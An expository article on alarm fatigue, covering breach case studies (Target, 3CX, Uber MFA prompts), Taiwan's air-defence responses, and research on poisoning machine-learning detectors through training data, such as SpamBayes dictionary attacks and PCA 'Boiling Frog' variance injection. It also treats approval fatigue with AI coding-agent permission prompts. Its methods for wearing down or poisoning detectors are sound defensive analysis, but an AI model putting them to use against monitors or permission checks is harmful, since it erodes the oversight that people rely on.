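Controllers and residents can also often check an alarm themselves by looking at a radar screen or the sky. A controller who has already seen the two aircraft does not depend on the alarm and has less reason to resent it. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), another study of air traffic control, separates unjustified alarms from "nuisances", which are correct under the system's settings but continue after the controller has dealt with the problem. People may well forgive an alarm they can explain. The stakes also differ,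 since a controller who ignores a true alarm may cause a collision, while a student who ignores one loses part of a bonus.

A security operations center is more like the laboratory, because alarms arrive all day, analysts record a verdict on each one, and the data behind an alarm take effort to read. The tornado studies should therefore not reassure a security manager much. They are more relevant to an alarm that sounds a few times a year, although people can stop trusting even a public siren if it gives false alarms often enough. A resident of Carnation, a town whose siren has repeatedly sounded by mistake, told Nautilus that another alarm would probably still give her a rush of panic, but that she would wait and try to find out whether it was real before acting.

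### A model of overloaded attention

Huang and Zhu developed RADAMS, their model of alarm floods, from a simpler model in *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks* (2021). In the simpler model, feints and real attacks arrive one after another at random times. Each one raises an alarm that shows where the event occurred (in an application, the network or physical equipment) but not whether it was a feint. The operator can inspect only one alarm at a time and switches to the next as soon as it arrives. An inspection that ends too early cannot produce a correct verdict.

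Let β be the average number of alarms per minute and τ the minutes that a proper inspection takes. The chance that the operator finishes before the next alarm arrives is

e^(−βτ)

If an inspection takes one minute and alarms come once a minute on average, the operator finishes 37% of inspections. At three alarms a minute, the figure drops to 5%.

Huang and Zhu's remedy is to make only every m-th alarm conspicuous and leave the others unexamined. The operator then has until the next conspicuous alarm, and the chance of finishing becomes

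e^(−βτ) · [1 + βτ + (βτ)²/2! + … + (βτ)^(m−1)/(m−1)!]

Planned inattention helps a badly overloaded operator but can reduce the number of alarms completed when the load is lighter. At three alarms a minute, showing only every fourth one raises the operator's chance of finishing each alarm shown from 5% to 65%. The operator then completes 16% of all alarms, about three times as many as before. At one alarm a minute, the same policy reduces the completed share from 37% to 25%.

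Besides counting completed inspections, Huang and Zhu assign a reward to each correct verdict and a penalty to each wrong verdict and each alarm left undecided. In one simulation, the total risk fell as they raised m to about 4, then rose again as the harm from skipped alarms began to outweigh the benefit of better inspections. They call this the "law of rational risk-reduction inattention". In another simulation, they made the penalty for undecided alarms much larger, and the risk rose with every increase in m, so the best policy was to glance at every alarm. "Law" therefore seems a strong word, since the result depends on the penalties chosen.

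The study had no human subjects. Huang and Zhu chose the numbers themselves, including a mix in which 60% of alarms came from feints and 40% from real attacks. Few security teams see such a high share of real attacks. The simulated operator also has no memory and gives the thousandth feint as much attention as the first, so the model does not capture distrust. The policy skips alarms by their place in the sequence, so an attacker who worked out the pattern could try to time the real attack to coincide with a skipped alarm.

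RADAMS is more realistic in some of these respects. Its software learns which categories of alarm to play down, and its simulated operator follows patterns found in human psychology research, such as the Yerkes–Dodson law that people perform best under moderate stress. In the simulations, this strategy cut the risk by up to 20% compared with showing every alarm in the usual way. Huang and Zhu also found what they call an attacker's dilemma, in which the most destructive floods take more resources than the attacker can sustain. Although the psychological patterns are based on human data, the 20% figure comes from simulated operators, and a trial with working analysts could give a quite different result.

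### Alarms that security staff passed over

A well-known case of ignored computer alarms is the 2013 theft of card data from the American retailer Neiman Marcus. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2014, from an internal investigation, that the intruders had set off almost 60,000 alarms. The company's systems deleted the card-stealing program from the payment registers every day, and the intruders kept putting it back. They had given it nearly the same name as the company's payment software. According to a company spokeswoman, the alarms made up about 1% or less of each day's entries in the security logs.

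These alarms came from a real attack, and nothing in the report suggests that the intruders wanted them. The case also doesn't clearly show alarm fatigue. Staff who investigated the first hundred alarms and then gave up would have been fatigued, but staff who never saw those entries among tens of thousands of others would have been overloaded. Customers' cards were stolen either way, but the two problems have different remedies. More analysts might help with overload, but they would not restore trust in a detector that is usually wrong.

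*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21. The practitioners complained of very large numbers of false alarms, but on closer questioning, many of these turned out to be what the researchers call "benign triggers". The detector had correctly noticed something unusual, but there was a legitimate explanation, such as an administrator testing the network. Benign triggers resemble the nuisance alarms of air traffic control.

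Analysts who know their organization can dismiss benign triggers quickly, and the volume of alarms forces them to. Huang and Zhu cite an industry estimate that organizations spend nearly 21,000 hours a year on false alarms, about the working time of ten people. But an attacker can exploit analysts' local knowledge by imitating activity they already know how to explain. Interviews cannot show how often this happens, because analysts do not know which attacks they have dismissed. The interview study also predates the AI systems that now do some of the triage.

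### When fatigue produces consent

Many companies protect accounts by sending a prompt to the employee's phone whenever someone enters the correct password, and the login succeeds only if the employee approves. An unexpected prompt is in effect an alarm, since it means that somebody else has the password. Ignoring an alarm usually helps the attacker, but here it blocks the login, so the attacker has to wear the employee down until he or she taps "approve".

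In September 2022, according to the ride-hailing company Uber, an attacker who had probably bought a contractor's password tried repeatedly to log in to the contractor's account. Each attempt sent the contractor an approval prompt. The contractor did not approve the first ones but eventually accepted one. The attacker reportedly also posed as Uber's technical staff and told the contractor that the prompts would stop once he approved. If so, the contractor was deceived as well as worn down. Fatigue made the false explanation attractive because it offered a seemingly harmless way to stop the prompts.

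Number matching makes this kind of consent harder to give. The login screen shows a short number, which the employee must type into the phone to complete the login. An employee who has not tried to log in has no number to type, so a careless or irritated tap does not let the attacker in. Microsoft made number matching compulsory for prompts in its Authenticator app in 2023. An attacker can still phone the employee, read out the number and persuade them to type it, but can no longer succeed just by sending prompts repeatedly.

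Many AI coding agents ask for permission before they change a file or run a command on a user's computer. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its agent Claude Code approve 93% of these requests. The company treats this as a sign of approval fatigue, and it may be one, but careful users would also approve nearly all the requests if nearly all were harmless. The unanswered alarms in air traffic control have the same weakness as evidence. A better test would add a few harmful requests and measure how many of them users approve early in a session and again after several hours.

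Other figures from Anthropic suggest that users change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Some may have stopped checking each step and started watching the work as a whole, much as a controller watches the radar without waiting for the alarm. This is reasonable when the agent's mistakes are visible and easy to undo, but it gives less protection against a single harmful command, which may finish before the user notices it.

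## How an automatic response gets loosened

Complaints about false alarms usually lead defenders to loosen a system rather than remove it. The person who makes the change often has a sensible reason and expects to reverse it later. An administrator may shrink the area an alarm covers, exempt one program from it, or require a person to approve a step that used to be automatic. An air force may send something cheaper than a fighter, and the police may stop coming to an address.

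An attacker cares how much of the defense each change removes, how long the change lasts, and whether outsiders can detect it. Changes differ greatly in how easy they are to detect. A thief can hear that a siren has stopped, but no pilot near Guam in 1997 could have known that a warning system on the ground was off.

### Shrinking the area an alarm covers

Air traffic controllers on Guam, a US island in the Pacific, had a system that compared each aircraft's height with a map of the terrain and warned them when an aircraft was flying too low or was about to. The controllers thought it raised far too many false alarms. The system covered a circle with a radius of 55 nautical miles around the radar. In March 1993 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, prepared new settings that suppressed every warning within 54 nautical miles of the radar. The new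 settings left warnings only in a ring one nautical mile wide, far out at sea, with about 3.6% of the original area.

According to the *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), from the National Transportation Safety Board's crash investigation, staff at Guam, the FAA's regional office and its technical center reportedly agreed to this as a temporary measure until somebody found a better solution. No record of the agreement exists. The change took effect in February 1995. FAA evaluators noticed it that July but listed it as information requiring no action. A new software version carried the setting over in April 1996, and the evaluators who came in 1997 did not mention it.

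On 6 August 1997, at night and in rain, Korean Air flight 801 descended too early and hit high ground about three miles from the airport, killing most of the people on the plane. The board mainly blamed the captain, who had prepared and flown the approach badly, and the two crew members who failed to check him effectively. It named the suppressed warning as a contributing factor. The FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022), which reproduces the board's conclusions, says the system would have given a visible and audible warning about 64 seconds before the crash. The board considered this enough time for the radar controller to alert the crew through the tower and for the crew to climb.

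That chain depended on several people reacting promptly, and the radar controller had stopped following the flight. Guam's long-range radar had its own, cruder warning system, which still worked. It showed a silent warning on a screen about six seconds before the crash, and nobody acted on it. An audible alarm a minute earlier would have been much harder to miss. The studies of air traffic control found that controllers usually notice a problem before the alarm sounds, so they need the alarm most when they are looking elsewhere.

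The FAA restored the system 17 days after the crash, with its settings adjusted to reduce false alarms. About 18 nuisance alarms a day remained, so a less drastic remedy had probably been available for years. But once the alarms stopped, nobody at Guam had much reason to look for it. When the FAA checked its other sites, test flights at Florence, South Carolina, revealed another suppressed area that nobody had known about. The FAA also found that staff at Fayetteville, North Carolina, had not adapted the system to a new radar.

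Narrowing an alarm this way can remove nearly all of its protection while leaving it officially in service. An attacker would have trouble exploiting the gap, however, because it isn't visible outside the radar room. According to the evaluators' 1995 report, the FAA had issued a public notice about the suppressed warnings, although investigators could not find one. A notice would have helped pilots, but it would also have revealed the gap to any attacker.

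### Exempting a trusted program

Exclusions for single programs leave everything else guarded, but an attacker may already control the excluded program. By March 2023, attackers had hidden malicious code in the official desktop app of 3CX, which makes software for office phone calls. Security specialists call this a supply-chain attack because the victims receive the harmful code from a supplier they trust. According to CERT NZ's *Supply Chain Attack against 3CXDesktopApp* (2023), a New Zealand government warning, the compromised versions carried a valid-looking digital signature, which computers use to recognize genuine products.

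SentinelOne, a security company, saw a sharp rise in alarms about 3CX's desktop app from 22 March. 3CX claimed 600,000 customer companies and 12 million daily users, according to IT Supply Chain's *SmoothOperator*, which republishes SentinelOne's account. Also on 22 March, a customer asked on 3CX's forum whether other people were getting the alarms. Goodin (2023), in *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action*, reports that the support team knew of the alarms for a week without acting on them. Some support staff told customers that the alarms might be a SentinelOne false positive, according to BleepingComputer's *Hackers compromise 3CX desktop app in a supply chain attack*.

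3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, denied that the company had ignored the alarms. In a statement summarized in Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023), he said 3CX had checked the app twice, some days apart, on VirusTotal, a website that runs a file through many companies' scanners, and got a clean result both times. He added that false positives were not unusual for calling software.

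The check was weak evidence because a file scan mainly looks for code already known to be harmful, so it is likely to miss new malicious code from a trusted supplier. SentinelOne's product had flagged what the app did when it ran. Three security companies published warnings on 29 March, and the next day Galea confirmed that the app contained malware and told customers to remove it. ITPro's *3CX CEO suggests state-sponsored hackers behind supply chain malware attack* reports that he wrote that 3CX had heard of the issue on the evening of the 29th. That fits the forum thread only if 3CX did not count the earlier alarms as an issue, having already decided that they were false.

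The number of customers who loosened their defenses that week is unknown. Kowatek's *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious, but took no action*, a reworded copy of Goodin's article, describes one user who decided that SentinelOne's product was at fault and created exceptions so that the app could run. This single case is thin evidence. 3CX could not create exceptions on its customers' computers, but an administrator has a defensible reason to create one when a supplier says an alarm is probably false.

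CERT NZ says the malicious code waited seven days before it contacted the attackers' servers. It could then install programs that steal information, and in some cases the attackers operated the victim's computer directly. An administrator who exempted the app on the first day would have grown more confident in the decision over a quiet week, and the exclusion would have been in force when the harmful stage began.

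When an attacker's program keeps running and reports back, the attacker can tell fairly easily that an exclusion exists or that nobody is reacting. Public warnings gave 3CX's customers a reason to look again. An exclusion for a less famous program might remain for years and cover every later version, unless the administrator gave it an end date.

### Making an automatic step wait for a person

Target, an American retailer, kept its alarm covering everything but switched off the automatic response that could have followed. In late 2013, thieves stole the data of 40 million payment cards from the company. Riley, Elgin and colleagues (2014) investigated the theft for Bloomberg Businessweek in *Missed Alarms and 40 Million Stolen Credit Card Numbers*, and most later accounts rely on their article.

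The Star Tribune reported that Target had bought a detection tool from the security company FireEye for $1.6 million. On 30 November the tool raised an alarm about unfamiliar malware. Staff in Bangalore passed the alarm to the main security team in Minneapolis. That team looked into it briefly and decided to do nothing, according to Help Net Security's *Target failed to act on malware alerts and signs of breach*. More alarms came on 2 December, when the thieves installed another version of the malware. They had not yet begun sending out the stolen data, according to a passage quoted in Schneier's *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach* (2014). Target told Congress that it investigated only after the US Department of Justice contacted it in mid-December.

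The tool could also delete malware as soon as it found any. Two people who had audited its performance told Bloomberg that Target's team had turned this function off, but did not say why. Gizmodo's *Target knew about its massive hack* quotes Bloomberg's suggestion, from two people familiar with the company's security work, that staff may still have viewed the tool with some skepticism. Target had finished testing it in May, after several months, and was still extending it to the rest of its network.

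Distrust of a new tool is different from fatigue. A team that does not yet know how often a detector is wrong has good reason to keep it from deleting files, particularly on checkout machines in the weeks before Christmas. Help Net Security says that turning off automatic deletion was apparently not unusual. *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014) relays a Reuters report in which experts also thought it understandable that staff might pass over the alarms. Nobody has suggested that the thieves set off false alarms beforehand to cause any of this.

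After the change, the tool flagged the file and left it to someone else to delete. This works only if a person acts on the alarm, and at Target nobody did for about two weeks, even though the tool gave the alarms its highest urgency rating. Each later version of the malware gave the team another chance to respond, but by then they had already judged the first alarm unimportant.

Bloomberg's article states that the deletion function could have stopped the theft without human help. This is probably too confident, since daily deletion did not stop the thieves at Neiman Marcus. Automatic deletion would at least have forced Target's thieves to return repeatedly, and they would have lost some of the data.

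Even without knowing about the setting, the thieves could check for an automatic response by seeing whether their program was still on the machine the next morning. The setting also had no natural end. A team usually turns on automatic responses once it trusts the tool, but someone has to review the tool's record first, and that is easy to postpone while the alarms keep the same people busy.

### Sending something cheaper

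Taiwan is the best-documented case in which an adversary deliberately caused the activity. Taiwan identifies and tracks approaching aircraft in an air defense identification zone that extends well beyond its sovereign airspace. Chinese military aircraft enter the zone regularly. In 2020, Taiwan at first sent up fighters every time they did. Although people carried out this response, it was so regular that it worked much like an automatic one.

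The cost soon became a political issue. In October 2020 the defense minister told parliament that the air force had scrambled 2,972 times that year at a cost of NT$25.5 billion (about US$886 million), according to *Taiwan says has spent almost $900 million scrambling against China this year*. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Assessing the Patterns of PLA Air Incursions into Taiwan's ADIZ* (2021) puts the cost of the response at US$1.09 billion, nearly 9% of the defense budget.

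These totals probably exaggerate what the Chinese flights added. In the same month, a senior officer roughly estimated that maintenance would need NT$2 billion more than the year before and fuel NT$1 billion more (Taipei Times, 2020). *Tsai defiant as Taiwan's anti-China jet flights double*, in The Vibes, cites a local media estimate of at least NT$4.1 billion for the fighter flights. A military source told Chung (2021) that an hour of scrambling cost at least NT$1 million (*Taiwan reveals high cost of PLA aggressive sorties*). At exactly that rate, NT$25.5 billion would pay for more than eight flying hours per scramble, which is a lot even for a pair of fighters. The minister's figure may therefore include pay, training and upkeep that Taiwan would have paid for anyway.

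Even the smaller sums were a burden on an aging fleet, and the ministry began to change its response in October 2020, according to Newsweek's *Taiwan air force flew 1,000 extra hours deterring China threat* (2021). The deputy defense minister, Chang Che-ping, told parliament the following March that the air force had first sent fighters each time, then slower aircraft when the Chinese aircraft were slow, and now mostly tracked the intruders with ground-based missile units. The Taipei Times (2021) quotes him as saying, "We are considering the war of attrition issue."

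The ministry's other stated reason was to spare fighter pilots and ground crews. According to an earlier Taipei Times article (2021), the ministry reported to parliament that interceptions had used about 1,000 hours of training flights in 2020. It added that training had not suffered, because total training hours had risen by 3%. Taiwan did not stop sending up planes entirely. On the day Chang explained the change, ten Chinese aircraft entered the zone, and Taiwan sent up planes and tracked the Chinese aircraft with missiles, according to Taiwan News.

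Chinese flights then increased, though the size of the increase depends on what one counts. The defense publication Janes reports the number of flights into the zone, while *China incursions surge 15-fold* (Chen and Hetherington, 2026) reports figures from Taiwan's ruling party.

| Year | Flights into the zone (Janes) | Ruling party's count (Chen and Hetherington) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | 380 |
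| 2021 | 972 | 960 |
| 2022 | 1,597 | 1,738 |
| 2023 | 1,669 | 4,734 |
| 2024 | 3,615 | 5,107 |
| 2025 | – | 5,709 |

The columns roughly agree up to 2022 and then diverge. The party probably switched from counting flights into the zone to counting all flights near the island. If so, its fifteenfold increase compares two different things. By Janes's count, the flights rose a little less than fourfold between 2021 and 2024.

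That growth makes the old policy look unsustainable. In 2020 Taiwan sent up 2.13 aircraft for every Chinese jet that entered the zone. At that ratio, the 3,615 Chinese flights in 2024 would have required about 7,700 Taiwanese flights, or 21 a day.

China flew fewer military flights near Taiwan in 2026. Zhang (2026), in *Why PLA jet sorties near Taiwan dropped to a 3-year low*, counted 1,334 in the first half of the year, less than half as many as a year earlier. Connell (2026), in *Strait Snapshot, October 2026 Update*, counted 232 in October, 27% fewer than in October 2025. Experts whom Zhang consulted thought better relations between China and the United States might be one reason for the drop. If so, the number of flights depends on politics at least as much as on any plan to exhaust Taiwan's pilots.

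Taiwan has meanwhile kept a mixed response. Lee and Wang (2026) write in *Air force holds F-16V jets drill* that the air force still scrambles almost every day. NDTV Profit's *Taiwan Detects 5 PLA Aircraft Sorties, 8 PLAN Vessels Around Island* (2026) lists patrol aircraft, ships and coastal missile systems as the usual response in August. A ministry press release from October 2025, *Defense News* (2025), describes the planes sent only as "mission aircraft", which might or might not mean fighters. These sources don't show how often Taiwan now responds to a flight without sending aircraft.

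### Was Taiwan's change a defeat?

The case for calling China's patrols near Taiwan an alarm-fatigue attack starts from China's apparent aims. If Beijing wanted to wear down Taiwan's air force until it stopped meeting every flight, the patrols succeeded within about a year. Chinese pilots can also see immediately whether a fighter comes to meet them. In *Enemy Threats and R.O.C. Armed Forces Preparedness* (2025), Taiwan's defense ministry warned that the patrols shorten its warning and response times and raise the risk that training turns into an exercise and an exercise into war. An attack that began as one more patrol would look ordinary at first, and a fighter pilot already alongside might notice the difference sooner than a radar operator.

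The argument for tracking these flights with missile units instead of sending fighters seems stronger, because the fighters could do so little. TaiwanPlus' *Why Does China Intrude Into Taiwan's Air Defense Identification Zone?* explains that Taiwan can only monitor foreign aircraft that are inside the zone but outside its own airspace. A missile unit can monitor them too. It is worse than a pilot at identifying an aircraft by eye or escorting it away, but it does not wear out an airframe, and it is already tracking the target if the flight turns out to be an attack. An opinion article in Asia Times adds that squadrons do not hold territory. A flight that nobody meets gives China no lasting claim, because Taiwan can send fighters to the same place the next day.

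Other countries have made similar choices. Su Tzu-yun, a researcher at an institute funded by Taiwan's defense ministry, told the Taipei Times that NATO members and Japan check an intruder's course by radar before they commit fighters. Asia Times reports that under a new policy, Japan's interceptions of Chinese aircraft fell from 851 in 2016 to 331 in nine months of fiscal 2020. Japan's Ministry of Defense (2021) confirms the second figure. At that rate, the full-year total would be about 440, so interceptions did fall, but by less than the difference between the two figures.

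On balance, the change looks like a sound adjustment to pressure. The ministry made the decision openly, kept the radar watch at full strength, and could reverse the change with an order. Taiwan's premier said in 2021 that pilots could respond within six minutes. However, China did impose costs, and the cheaper response still depends on someone recognizing the one patrol that is different. Su also advised the air force to vary how often it intercepted and how many aircraft it sent, which would deny China the kind of feedback that the thief in Athens got from a muttering guard.

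### Losing the response by rule

Some alarms are answered by people who don't own them, such as the police. Most burglar alarms that reach the police are false, and many forces limit how often they will respond to false alarms at one address. Under the national policy that British forces follow, an intruder alarm normally loses its police response after three false calls within twelve months. Some American cities send officers only after a person or a camera has confirmed a break-in.

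Suppose careless staff at a jeweller's have already caused two false calls this year. An outsider who causes a third, without damaging anything, can end the police response to that shop. The next alarm brings only the keyholder, who may live half an hour away and does not want to confront a burglar. The police stop responding because the shop has reached a published limit, not because they are tired or suspicious, so an attacker can find out in advance how many false calls are needed.

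The attacker cannot see the count of false alarms but can see whether a police car comes. The withdrawal typically lasts for months, until the owner has fixed the system and gone long enough without another false call, and further induced alarms could extend it. Unlike the passengers at Guam, the owner at least learns of the change and can hire a guard. Police records are unlikely to show how often burglars exploit the rule on purpose, because a call with no sign of a break-in looks the same whether a person or a loose window caused it.

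These rules also separate the decision from its risk. The police avoid wasted trips, but the shop bears the loss if the next alarm is real. At Target and in Taiwan, the same organization saved the effort and bore the risk, so it had more reason to weigh one against the other.

### Which of these defenders faced an attacker who wanted false alarms

Only Taiwan's response changed under pressure from an adversary that deliberately caused the activity. But China also had other reasons to fly, including training and political signaling, and Taiwan always knew who was responsible. The Athens case, in which the guard thought his equipment was broken, is closer to a pure alarm-fatigue attack.

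These three cases cannot show that provoking false alarms works, because no attacker in them was trying to do it. Guam had no adversary, and its nuisance alarms came from the hills and the software. The attackers at Target and 3CX set off genuine alarms and would have preferred to set off none. The cases do show that competent organizations loosen their defenses for ordinary reasons, and that the change can survive inspections, software updates and, at Target, repeated warnings of the highest urgency. An attacker who provokes false alarms would add to the existing pressure to loosen defenses.

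## False alarms aimed at detectors that learn

At Guam, at Target and in Taiwan, people decided to loosen the response, but some detectors can become looser without anyone deciding it. They learn from past data what normal activity looks like, and many retrain every week or every night because normal activity changes. An attacker who can add to that data can change what the detector flags later, without having to tire or annoy the defenders.

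Suppose a company's detector learns how much data each computer usually sends out at night and raises an alarm when one sends far more. An intruder makes one computer send out large, harmless files each night. The detector raises alarms for the first few nights, but the analysts find nothing wrong. At the next retraining, the detector learns that large transfers are usual for that computer, so the alarms stop and the intruder can send stolen files at the same hour. The same sequence occurred in Athens, except that there a guard decided to switch off the alarm, while here a scheduled retraining stops it.

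*Poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment*, a research article from the Finnish security company F-Secure, describes a subtler version. The detector pools data from many computers on which programs normally start which others, and treats rare pairs as suspicious. The cut-off for "rare" depends on how all the pairs score. One computer can therefore contribute records of many odd but harmless pairs, which fill the rare end of the scale and push the cut-off down. The pair the attacker needs may then no longer count as rare enough to flag. Analysts who looked through the odd records would find nothing connected with the later attack, because the attacker never had to try it out beforehand.

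### Causing false alarms through training data

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, classified attacks on learning systems by how they work and what they damage. A causative attack alters the data that a system trains on, while an exploratory attack only probes the trained system. An integrity attack gets intrusions accepted as normal, and an availability attack causes so many errors, including false alarms, that the system becomes effectively unusable. A causative availability attack therefore makes a detector unusable by altering its training data. Barreno and colleagues wrote that an attacker might use one to force an administrator to disable the detector.

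The large nightly transfers are an integrity attack, since they end with a missed theft. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, who study detectors for physical equipment, also distinguish between making a detector unusable and preparing to evade it. They explain that it is hard to do serious physical damage while evading a neural-network detector, so an attacker with that goal may first try to corrupt the detector through its training data.

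After a causative availability attack, other people's ordinary activity sets off the false alarms. The attacker doesn't have to be present when they sound, unlike the thief in Athens, whom the guard might have caught at the balcony door. An investigator could check a hundred alarms and find only employees doing their jobs. The evidence of the attack is in the training data, where few people would look.

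*The security of machine learning*, a later survey by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), describes an "allergy attack" that Chung and Mok devised against Autograph, a system that wrote its own rules for blocking computer worms. Autograph looked for machines that behaved as if a worm had infected them, then wrote rules to block traffic like theirs. Chung and Mok's machine first behaved suspiciously enough that Autograph flagged it, then sent traffic that resembled legitimate requests to a particular service. Autograph learned to block those requests from everyone. An administrator who discovers that a defense has cut off the company's own customers will probably require approval for its new rules, much as Target's team kept its new tool from deleting files.

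### The dictionary attack on a spam filter

In 2008, the same research group at Berkeley measured a causative availability attack on SpamBayes, a free spam filter with over 700,000 downloads. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, assumed that an organization retrains the filter regularly on the mail it receives. SpamBayes gives every word a score. If s is the share of spam messages in the training data that contain the word, and h the share of legitimate messages that do, the score is

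s / (s + h)

A word that appears only in spam scores 1, and a word that appears only in legitimate mail scores 0. The filter adjusts the scores of words it has rarely processed, then combines the scores of the most informative words into a score for the whole message. By default, it marks messages that score above 0.9 as spam, those at or below 0.15 as legitimate, and the rest as "unsure".

In the dictionary attack, the attacker sends messages that contain a huge number of ordinary words. Whoever labels the training data marks these messages, correctly, as spam. A filter trained on them treats those words as stronger evidence of spam, so it is more likely to flag later legitimate mail that uses them.

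Suppose an attacker adds 101 messages to a training set of 10,000, half of them spam, so that the attack messages make up 1% of the new total. If all 101 contain an uncommon word that had appeared in 5 legitimate messages and no spam, the word's spam score rises from 0 to about 0.95. If they all contain a common word that had appeared in 500 legitimate messages and 50 spam messages, its score rises only from 0.09 to 0.23. Most of the damage therefore comes from uncommon words, which are plentiful in ordinary mail.

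An attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail by using 90,000 words from Usenet discussion groups. A standard English dictionary did less damage because it lacked slang and common misspellings. The 2010 survey gives more detailed results for smaller training sets of about 1,000 messages, where the attacker again controlled 1%. The last row is a theoretical worst case, since no real message could contain every possible word.

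| Words in the attack messages | Legitimate mail recognized | Legitimate mail marked unsure | Legitimate mail marked spam | Spam marked spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 80% |
| English dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% | 98% |
| Usenet words | 47% | 29% | 24% | 99% |
| Every possible word | 4.6% | 12% | 83% | 100% |

As the last column shows, the attacked filter catches more spam than before, so at first the attack hurts a spammer who wants people to see advertisements. It helps him only if the user reacts. Nelson and colleagues predict that the user will either disable the filter or keep searching the spam folder for lost mail, and will see more spam either way.

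No users took part in the experiments, so this is a prediction. Somebody who loses a third of their mail will probably do something about it, but they could also erase the training data or install a different filter, either of which would undo the attack. The attack works better if the aim is only to stop a company from receiving its mail, because the damage is done before anyone reacts.

The attack is also less stealthy than one might expect from the 1% figure. When the attacker supplied 2% of the messages, the Usenet version contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the other training mail. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge this but set aside the possibility that a user might inspect the training data. They also note that some filters, such as SpamAssassin, use learning for only part of their decision, which would presumably weaken the attack.

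### A defense that raises the threshold by itself

One of the two defenses Nelson and colleagues tested, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), checks each message before the filter learns from it. RONI trains one small filter with the message and another without it, then compares how well they sort a set of labeled messages. If the message makes the filter clearly worse, RONI leaves it out of the training data. In a small test, RONI rejected every dictionary message and none of 120 ordinary spam messages.

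In a larger test in the 2010 survey, RONI again caught every dictionary message, but it also discarded about 3% of the harmless training mail, and training took around a hundred times as long. Barreno and colleagues add that RONI might reject the first examples of a new kind of spam because they differ so much from the old ones.

RONI works poorly against an attacker who wants to block one particular message, such as a rival's bid for a contract. The attacker fills spam with words the bid is likely to contain. Such spam has little effect on other mail, so the comparison reveals little. Even when the attacker knew every word of the target message, RONI removed only 25% of the attack messages. The victim has no reason to disable the filter, though, since all other mail arrives as usual.

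The other defense adjusts the thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of spam as well as those of legitimate mail, so new thresholds might still separate the two. The filter trains on half of its mail and uses its scores on the other half to choose the thresholds. With this defense, SpamBayes never marked legitimate mail as spam, however strong the attack. But it marked almost all spam as unsure, even when the attacker controlled only 1% of the messages.

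Some mail programs leave messages that the filter marks as unsure in the inbox. For people who use those programs, the spammer's advertisements now arrive even if nobody loses patience with the filter, because it has raised its own threshold in response to the false alarms. Nelson and colleagues called this test preliminary and planned to try other thresholds. Still, it suggests that a detector that automatically corrects for false alarms can loosen its own response, as an alarm-fatigue attacker hopes a person will.

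### Stretching what counts as normal

An attacker can also train the detector to accept a wider range of traffic, without provoking false alarms. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) tested this in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, using data from Abilene, an American research network with 12 hubs. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few patterns in which traffic on different links usually rises and falls together. It raised an alarm when a new reading departed too far from those patterns.

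The attacker in the study controls one hub and plans to take down a service by flooding a route through the network. In the week before the flood, the attacker adds irregular extra traffic to that route. When the detector retrains on that week's data, it learns that traffic there varies a lot, so the flood then looks like ordinary variation.

With clean training data, the detector missed 4% of floods. Adding about 4% extra traffic to the links along the route doubled the miss rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. In a slower version, called "Boiling Frog" in the study, the attacker increases the extra traffic gradually over several weeks. Growth of 5% a week over three weeks gave the attacker a 50% chance of escaping detection.

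These are integrity attacks, and the attacker would prefer not to set off any alarms. They matter for alarm fatigue because they affect the defender in the same way as a raised threshold. In some ways they are worse, because nobody decided to accept the extra traffic and nothing records when the detector began accepting it. When an administrator writes an exclusion, it stays in a list where a colleague may question it later.

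A detector that retrains can easily miss slow change because it compares the present with the recent past. For example, if it flags traffic more than 20% above the previous week's level, growth of 5% a week will never trigger it, even though traffic will double in a little over 14 weeks. The same doubling in a single night would set off the alarm. Excluding flagged data from training doesn't help, since the detector flags none of the small steps. An analyst who looks at the chart sees modest growth, which a busy company can explain in many ways.

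Comparing current traffic with a level fixed months ago would catch the slow doubling, but it would also raise an alarm about every company that simply grew. Barreno and colleagues, who warned in 2006 that gradual attacks on training data might be difficult to detect, suggested keeping a set of known intrusions and running the detector on them after each retraining. If the detector suddenly misses many of them, something has gone wrong with the training data. They described their defenses as speculative, and this one also depends on the test set including something close to the planned attack.

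Letting the PCA detector learn more patterns did not protect it. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) instead used robust statistics, which limit how far a small share of extreme data can pull a result. For example, if a billionaire moves to a village, the average income soars but the median hardly changes. They found that moderate poisoning brought the ordinary detector close to guessing, while the robust version performed far better. This protection assumes that most of the data is genuine. An attacker with months to spare may come to account for a large part of the traffic on a quiet route, and false values can move even a median a long way once they make up more than half of the data.

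*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* derives mathematical limits for a simpler detector, which treats an event as normal if it is close enough to the average of earlier events. An unconstrained attacker can poison it effectively, but the attack can become arbitrarily difficult if the attacker controls only part of the traffic or if the false-alarm rate has to stay below a limit.

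The limit on false alarms probably helps because an attacker who moves the average toward the planned attack also moves it away from some ordinary events, which then raise alarms. A rise in false alarms can therefore be a sign of poisoning. A defender who pauses retraining and examines the data may catch the attacker. A defender who loosens the detector instead loses this warning, and the attacker benefits from both the shifted average and the looser detector.

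### Discrediting a detector that never retrains

An attacker can't poison a detector with fixed settings, but can still make it look unreliable. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) studied this for websites that use software to moderate posts. (An older "red herring attack", from 2006, is unrelated and makes a virus detector learn the wrong features.) A classifier labels each post, for example as hate speech or not. A second program, the attack detector, looks for posts altered to fool the classifier and passes them to a human moderator.

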